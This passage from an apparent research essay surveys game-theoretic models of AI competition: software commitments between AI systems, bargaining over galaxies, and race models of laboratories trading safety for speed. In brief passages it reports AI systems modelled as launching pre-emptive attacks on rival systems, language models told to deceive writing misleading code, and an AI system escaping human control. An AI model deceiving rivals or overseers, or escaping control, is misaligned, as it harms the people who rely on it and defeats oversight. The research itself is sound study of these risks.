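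*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, argues that problems like these create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the choice facing the first of two powerful AI systems. An attack by the first system succeeds if it takes less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second system needs to prepare a defence. If the second system is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, an attack that takes 6 days will succeed. If the second system is only 15 days behind, an attack that takes 30 days will fail.

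In their model, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack. Inspection without binding promises could therefore be worse than no inspection, because the leader might learn that it could win.

### Commitments written in software

A binding promise would solve the gunslingers' problem, and software might provide one. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the contest for a prize of 100, each rival could submit a program that spends nothing and takes half the prize if the other program is identical, and spends 25 otherwise.

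If both rivals submit this program, each gets 50. A rival that submits anything else faces an opponent that spends 25, so it can gain at most 25. Neither has a reason to switch, so the peaceful split is now an equilibrium.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a much more general result for two-player games. Conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone, including unfair and wasteful outcomes. If each program responded to a mismatch by spending 100, a rival that broke the deal could gain nothing, so the same method would support a 90–10 split. Commitments make good deals possible, but the rivals must still agree on one.

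Some commitment procedures might do more. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, show that if two players make unconditional commitments in a particular order, they reach an efficient outcome whatever their payoffs. They also prove an impossibility result for four or more players. In a preliminary draft, Xiong (2019) presents a proof that a commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency.

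Poorly written conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both promise to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. The same problem would arise if two actors each promised to send one more probe than the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid it by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting action.

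A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself would fight a friendly program that differed by one character. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a more flexible program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two of these programs meet, each one's decision depends on the other's, but a result in logic guarantees that both will find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory so that a computer can check it. They also ran experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other, and found that more transparency supported more cooperation.

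These results concern short programs, and real AI systems are far harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret the other side's program approximately, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models could predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated game would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names gave no clues, and 84 percent when all the labels in the code were scrambled.

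Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote misleading code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. This result is encouraging, though an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a treaty about galaxies. Later models should read short programs better, but they will also have to read far more complicated rivals.

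AI systems might be able to make a treaty without reading each other completely. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If they then hand over their probes and factories to the successor, neither has to trust the other's original goals. They would still have to hand over everything that mattered, because a system that kept a hidden reserve could use it to break the treaty.

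### Demands that clash

Firm commitments can also cause fights. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover that their demands conflict. If one system were in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, discovering this would take about 2.5 million years.

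Each system could promise to back down if their demands clashed, but a rival that knew this could safely demand more. The agenda proposes a partial remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how rivals negotiate that leaves all of them better off whatever they would otherwise have demanded. For example, they could keep their demands but agree to fight without their most destructive weapons if those demands clash. However, rivals may demand more once a clash would do them less harm, and how to prevent this is still an open question.

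### Dividing a galaxy

Fearon finds the indivisibility of prizes the least convincing of his three explanations. States can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Cosmic resources are unusually easy to divide. Two actors could split billions of galaxies almost exactly in half and toss a coin for any left over. The loser of the toss might fight anyway, which is why Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Software that could enforce a treaty could also enforce the result of a coin toss.

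Some resources may be worth more in one piece. Wei Dai has suggested that this could be true of black holes, whose usefulness might grow faster than their mass. Suppose the value of matter rises with the square of its amount, so half of a prize worth 100 is worth only 25. An even split then gives each rival 25, the same as its expected net gain from a Tullock contest for the whole prize with r = 1. A coin toss for the whole prize gives each rival 50 on average. If the two rivals could own the prize jointly and share its benefits, each would get 50 for certain.

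### Arming for a better deal

Rivals who make a deal may still waste resources on arms, both to deter attack and to bargain for better terms. What each side can demand depends partly on what it would get from fighting, so both have a reason to build weapons they never use. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists the costs of peace among the reasons that rational states go to war.

A small extension of the Tullock contest shows how large the waste could be. Suppose two rivals first build arms worth a₁ and a₂. If they then fought, each one's chance of winning would equal its share of all the arms, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d of a prize worth V. They make a deal instead, in which each gets what it would expect from fighting plus half of what peace saves. The first rival ends up with

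(a₁ / (a₁ + a₂)) · (1 − d)V + dV/2 − a₁

The second term doesn't depend on arms, so this is a Tullock contest for a prize of (1 − d)V. Together the rivals spend half of that on arms. The table shows the losses for a prize worth 100.

| Share of the prize that fighting would destroy | Lost to arms if they make a deal | Total lost if they arm and fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 |
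| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 80% | 10 | 90 |

By the time the rivals make the deal, they have already wasted half the prize on arms, so the deal saves only what fighting would have destroyed. If the larger force always won, equal rivals would spend twice as much on arms.

To avoid this loss, rivals have to agree before they arm and then check that nobody is arming in secret. AI inspectors could help. An actor with more factories might still get better terms without building any weapons, because everyone would know how many it could build.

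### The advantage of being willing to lose everything

Some actors can get better terms because destruction bothers them less. Dai illustrated this in the 2026 discussion with a game that at most one of two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, and pressing then gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

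If A passes, B will press, because pressing gives B an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A knows this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B gets everything it wants without taking any risk.

Nothing is wasted, but A loses because it cares whether anyone survives to use the prize. If B also valued the other side's victory at 2, both players would pass and each would get 2.5 on average. If both valued the other side's victory at 0, A would press, and there would be a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

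The result depends on the exact numbers. If the button worked 70 percent of the time instead of 60, pressing it would be worth 2.1 to A, and A would no longer surrender. The safer button would therefore raise the chance of destruction from zero to 30 percent.

Better AI wouldn't remove this kind of advantage, and reliable commitments could strengthen it by making reckless threats more believable. A cautious actor could commit in advance to ignoring threats, but if the other side had already committed to carrying them out, both would lose.

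### When copying a rival isn't enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, if a future AI system whose goals conflict with human ones could use some strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much. They could decide later what to do with that influence.

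The argument for this comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI system controls 1 percent. If the people divide into 99 equal groups that each copy the system's strategy, all 100 players are in the same position. Each should expect an equal share of the future, so the people together should get 99 percent.

The argument holds only if the total is constant, so that whatever one player loses, another gains. When effort uses up the prize, copying keeps the shares equal but doesn't stop the total from shrinking. In the contest for 100, a rival that copies its opponent's spending of 25 still gets half the prize but nets 25 instead of 50. If each of 100 players adopted a strategy that used up half its resources, people would keep their 99 percent share, but it would be worth half as much.

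Threats can change the shares too. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1 percent of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99 percent can't copy this strategy, because they don't want the world destroyed. Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, but still considers it a good enough approximation to reason from.

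Ryan Greenblatt defended this view in the discussion with Dai. He argued that once people can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, competition for long-run resources is close to constant-sum, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai replied that the mere possibility of a destructive war violates the constant-sum condition. Both points can be right, because the possibility of war can determine how resources are divided even if no war happens and none are wasted.

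### Rivals who don't mind the waste

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be, as when settlers burn resources in a race that all of them would like to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them agree to stop, since nobody wants the waste. In the second, some actors have an advantage because of what they value. His main example is actors with locust values, who would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A civilization that wanted to fill the universe with paper clips would agree to slow down, because burning galaxies leaves less material for paper clips, but locusts have no such reason to agree.

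The rivals might still accept a different deal. In Dai's two-galaxy model, a contest with a locust actor leaves the ordinary player with 0.59 of a galaxy and gives the locust 71 percent of the new one. If the ordinary player gave up 80 percent of the new galaxy without a contest, it would finish with 0.7 of a galaxy. A locust that cared only about how much territory it gained would also do better, getting 80 percent of the new galaxy instead of 71.

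But in any such deal the ordinary player has to give up at least 71 percent of the new galaxy, whereas an opponent like itself would have accepted half. The deal also saves only the ordinary player's resources, because the locust will burn its own share. If the locust values the burning itself, even this deal may be impossible.

Greenblatt thinks the actors who would be negotiating are unlikely to have strong locust values. Nobody has an obvious reason to build an AI system that wants only expansion, though a race that selected settlers for speed might produce such values without anyone choosing them. If locusts are rare, everyone else could agree to stop them while they are weak. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of values except locust values.

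Containing them might take little material. Sending a 500-ton guard probe at 0.96c to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe would use about 1 percent of the Sun's mass, including fuel. The probes could then build whatever else they needed at each star.

The political harm could be much greater. Carlsmith considers bans on creating actors with locust values, as well as limits on settlement, population growth, new technology and military power. Some authority would have to enforce these rules everywhere for an extremely long time, and it could become tyrannical or stop its subjects from learning and changing. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control, at least over locusts. He adds that a locust future might not be worthless, because actors capable of building starships might also be conscious and curious.

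### Agreeing before anyone leaves

The farther apart rivals are, the harder it is to enforce an agreement. Two actors in the inner solar system could detect some violations within minutes. If an actor in Andromeda broke a treaty, a rival in the Milky Way would not find out for 2.5 million years, and any response would take at least as long again to arrive. The expansion of space will eventually put many galaxies beyond each other's reach, and rivals in those galaxies will then be unable to punish each other.

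Rivals would therefore have to build any treaty between galaxies into the probes. Before launch, they could inspect each other's designs and agree on instructions that every probe and its copies must follow. The instructions would have to survive billions of years of copying, and the rivals would have to prevent secret launches, because nobody could catch a probe that had left a year earlier at close to the speed of light. Civilizations that began in different galaxies would not have this early chance to agree.

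Rivals who start in the same solar system would have the chance to reach an agreement, but their AI systems may not yet be able to make one. Clifton warns that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or build successors that others can trust. Stopping to develop those abilities could also put an actor dangerously far behind its rivals.

If all the rivals waited to launch, they could spend a thousand years learning to write reliable treaties and, at the rate Ord estimates, lose only about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. They would first need a simpler agreement not to launch during that time, which they could enforce with ordinary inspections because they would still be close together.

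If they get that far, AI could plausibly remove most of the obstacles that come from hidden strength and untrustworthy promises, along with the problem of dividing the prize. It would help much less with clashing demands, reckless threats and locust values, because those don't come from a lack of information or trust.

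## Risk as a way of paying in the race for AI leadership

By the time anyone can send probes to other galaxies, one actor might be so far ahead in AI and space industry that it could take the galaxies with little effort. The competition could still have wasted a lot, because rivals could have seen this coming and fought over the lead earlier.

Suppose two equal actors expect to compete for galaxies worth 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Before that, they race to develop better AI, and the winner will get ten times as much out of each unit of effort in the later contest. They then spend only 16.5 between them on the later contest, from which the leader expects a net gain of 82.6 and the laggard 0.8. This gap makes winning the AI race worth almost 82, and if that race is also a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend 41 on it between them. The total is about 57, more than the 50 they would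 have spent on a single even contest for the galaxies.

### Whether an early lead would last

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do most work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

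Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its size, so the bigger of two separate economies pulls away. If one starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40, the first has 67 percent by the time it has doubled, 86 percent when it has grown tenfold and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

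Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States above that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, especially for computer chips. Doing without them might temporarily cut its output to a third, but an economy that doubled every year could soon recover.

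Forethought takes copying more seriously. Imitating is easier than inventing, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI. The leading country's companies would want to sell their AI to those factories, which would then build the new robots abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The leading country's partners might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

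A single company is less likely to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery. That machinery must then double every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, growth eventually slows and the laggards catch up. But if countries divide the solar system in proportion to their output while one country produces 90 percent of the total, that country keeps its 90 percent share. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of output could grab nearly everything.

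The essay on the three stages of competition describes the same sequence: control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. Its author guesses that the first stage carries about 70 percent of the weight in determining the long-term future, the second about 30 percent and the third almost none. One reader objected that no faction with the necessary technology would let another start building in space a year before it did. If that is right, the second stage is less likely to produce a single winner, but the race to begin is more intense.

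### Paying with the prize itself

Rivals in the race for AI leadership can compete by taking risks as well as by spending material and energy. Without that option, an early race on Earth would hardly matter on a cosmic scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that spends extra months on testing can lose customers to less cautious competitors that release their products first. If it skips the tests, it releases sooner but accepts a higher chance that something goes badly wrong.

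If a catastrophe would destroy a prize worth V, a developer that adds q to the probability of catastrophe destroys qV on average. For the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts, adding one percentage point is equivalent, on average, to losing 200 million of them. This loss doesn't depend on how much the developer owns, so a company with rented computers could stake as much as a superpower.

A small extension of the Tullock contest shows how much rivals might stake. Suppose that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the risk they add, and that a catastrophe caused by either one ends everything for both. With two developers, the first expects

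(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) · V · q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)

With two developers, each does best by accepting a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that neither causes one is four in nine, so on average they lose 56 percent of the prize. Three developers lose 78 percent and ten lose 99.8 percent. In the ordinary Tullock contest with r = 1, the losses are 50, 67 and 90 percent. Competing by taking risks is more wasteful because a developer that burns its own fuel bears the whole loss, while part of the loss from risk falls on the others.

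Developers take much less risk when they care less about who wins. If each of two developers thinks the prize would be 80 percent as good in the other's hands, each accepts only about a 5 percent risk, and they lose 10 percent of the prize on average.

Risk also removes the two limits on how much one round of competition can destroy, which are the rivals' own wealth and the value of the prize. The prize's value is a limit only if a rival can stay out and keep what it has, but a rival that stays out can still lose it in a catastrophe that someone else causes.

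Suppose two actors own 100 each and could compete for a prize of 100. If only one races, there is a 55 percent chance that both lose everything. If both race, the chance is 60 percent. An actor that stays out while the other races keeps 45 on average. If it races too, it has a 40 percent chance of keeping its 100 and, if it does, an even chance of winning the prize, so it ends up with 60 on average. Each will therefore race if it expects the other to, although each would keep 100 if neither raced. If they split the prize peacefully, they would have 300 between them. If both race, they have 120 between them on average, so the expected loss is 180, almost twice the value of the prize.

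Drug companies also compete hard, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who refuse to approve untested drugs, and to the lawsuits and lost reputation that follow when a drug does harm. The companies therefore bear much of the risk themselves. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the AI race can stop only if the racers bear the losses from ruin, and derives how much liability that would take. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and courts might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

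### Three laboratories and a common rule

Formal work on this problem started with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues summarizes the earlier paper's main results: competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

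Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between three laboratories. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes after T months wins with a probability proportional to

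e^(−κT)

This is Hirshleifer's difference form with finishing dates in place of efforts, so each laboratory's chance of winning depends only on the gaps between the dates. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

The laboratories race because each will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the total risk over the whole period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of that threshold, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest. Under a common rule that maximized the three laboratories' joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 points would justify the month, since a delay that applies to all of them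 doesn't change who wins.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
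| Three laboratories, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs, not predictions, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that three racing laboratories use half their computing power for research. The model estimates how much difference a common rule would make if those inputs were right. If, at full speed, the race takes less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose to use half their computing power this way.

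The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether its effect is subtracted first or second. If speed stops affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first counts all the danger it creates, the chance drops to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of these two shares is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the gap is much smaller, and the contest explains 69 percent of it when subtracted first and 20 percent when subtracted second, or 44 percent on average.

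More safety work helps less than expected because laboratories respond by racing faster. If every laboratory has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same requirement under a common rule, the chance is 4.1 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

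Even the common rule is probably too hasty for anyone who cares about distant galaxies. It takes 51 months longer than the race, but at Ord's estimated rate, that delay puts less than a billionth of the reachable universe out of range. The laboratories are impatient for profits, so their common rule stops well before a patient owner of the cosmic prize would.

### When a rival's restraint is visible

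Companies rarely know exactly what their competitors are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how this affects two firms developing a technology. Both advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. Pushing the frontier may also set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the danger ends once both have stopped.

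A firm wants to continue as long as its own progress raises its profits proportionally faster than the risk builds up. If another month would permanently add 3 percent to profits and carry a 2 percent risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4 percent, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see the other stop, they never go past the point where the two rates are equal, because either can stop there knowing that the other will do the same.

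Firms may keep racing, however, if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and racing leads to disaster after about a year on average. Both firms should stop immediately. But if they take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which they race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped alone would lose ground for years while the danger continued.

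The outcome is worse if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, and suppose news takes two years on average to arrive. With the same numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or never. Above 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, and at 50 percent the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that stopping is attractive even when the rival probably won't stop.

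Faster news about a rival doesn't always make it easier for firms to stop racing. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop together when news takes three years to arrive. They can't when it takes one year, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm will risk stopping first only when news takes less than about seven months.

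In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is small, the firms race forever. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety, and if it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Secret progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A risk small enough to ignore each month can still add up to near-certain disaster if the race never ends.

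### Racing when even the winner loses

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. With enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

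The article adds that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds the same effect, but it is small. If one of three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace alone, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop in risk is about a quarter of the drop when all three follow the rule.

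Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, which leads to too little entry. Waiting to learn is more plausible when the risk is an ordinary product failure than when it is a catastrophe that no one would survive.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people took more risks when they were behind. The finding is tentative because it came from exploratory analysis. The game also left out the shared hazard that makes the other races so wasteful, since the danger fell only on the player who took the risk.

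### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that a state need not lose by pausing, contrary to the common view. In their model, each of two states can either race to build superintelligence or pause. Pausing is perfectly safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The 15 percent is an assumption based on surveys of researchers.

Two equally capable states for which winning is everything each have an even chance of winning eventually if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent when the technology is fairly predictable. The model's formulas then make a mutual pause stable if a catastrophe, compared with losing safely, is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever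 the other does, so a mutual pause depends on each trusting the other to pause. When one state is well ahead, the leader sometimes prefers to pause while the laggard keeps racing for its slim chance of overtaking.

For the cosmic prize, it makes more sense to assume that a catastrophe leaves a state with nothing, and to ask how good the state thinks a rival's victory would be compared with its own. By the same formulas, a mutual pause is stable if each state thinks a rival's victory would be at least 61 percent as good as its own. At about 90 percent, each would pause regardless of what the other did. A state that sees a rival's victory as no better than extinction will race. Hatred is therefore more dangerous than greed here, because greed also makes a state value survival.

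In the model, each state makes a single, irrevocable choice, but real governments can pause, watch and resume. Both states in the model also see the risk of catastrophe equally clearly, while real governments might disagree about whether catastrophe is likely.

### Is AI investment an all-pay auction?

People often compare spending on AI to bids in an all-pay auction. If that comparison were accurate, closely matched companies would together spend, on average, the whole value of the prize.

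A company that loses the race can still rent out its data centres and sell its models, but this does little by itself to reduce the waste. Suppose two equal companies compete for a prize of 100 and can recover 60 percent of whatever they spend. In an all-pay auction, they would bid two and a half times as much as they would if they could recover nothing, or 250 on average between them. They would recover 150 and lose 100, the same loss as with no recovery. Useful spending reduces the waste if the benefit goes to someone else, such as customers who pay less for an AI service than it is worth to them. Likewise, a chipmaker's profit on each chip is a transfer rather than waste.

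It is also doubtful that one company will take everything. Customers can switch to a later model, which is why a one-year lead wins the prize only 55 percent of the time in Gan's calibration. Several firms may make money at different levels, from chips to applications, though CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says they are still working out how. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that the competition between the United States and China isn't a race.

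Investors' budgets also limit the bids, but investors may stretch those budgets if they hope for a large prize. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an online essay, argues that no windfall awaits the first laboratory to reach AGI. It cites a SpaceX filing that puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in business applications. The whole world market for software and information technology is only $5–6 trillion. If the essay is right, bidders could lose more than the prize is worth, even with a sound strategy, because they overestimated its value, V.

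So the comparison describes the spending poorly. It fits risk better in one respect, because skipping safety tests leaves a competitor with nothing to resell. But in the models with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the outcome still depends a good deal on luck, and most of the waste comes from danger that falls on everyone.

### What a catastrophe would leave behind

All these models assume that a catastrophe ends the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh mainly have the end of the industry in mind, but the number of galaxies eventually settled could depend greatly on how the industry ends. If an accident killed thousands of people and governments then banned advanced AI for a century, the firms would lose their profits, but the delay would put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range. If humanity died out and nothing replaced it, no galaxies would be settled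 unless another civilization did so.

Loss of control to an AI system is harder to classify, because the system might settle the galaxies itself. There would then be almost no loss if only burned matter counted, but for someone who wanted the galaxies to contain good lives, the loss might be total, or partial if the system turned out to care about some of the same things.

The expected loss from an added risk q is therefore qfV, where V is the prize's value and f is the fraction of it that a typical catastrophe would destroy. In Gan's baseline, racing instead of following the common rule adds 69 percentage points of risk. The expected loss is then about 35 percent of the cosmic prize if f is one half, and about 7 percent if f is one tenth. Nobody has a good estimate of f, which depends partly on what people value and partly on how an AI system that had escaped control would behave once it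 had no rivals left to race.
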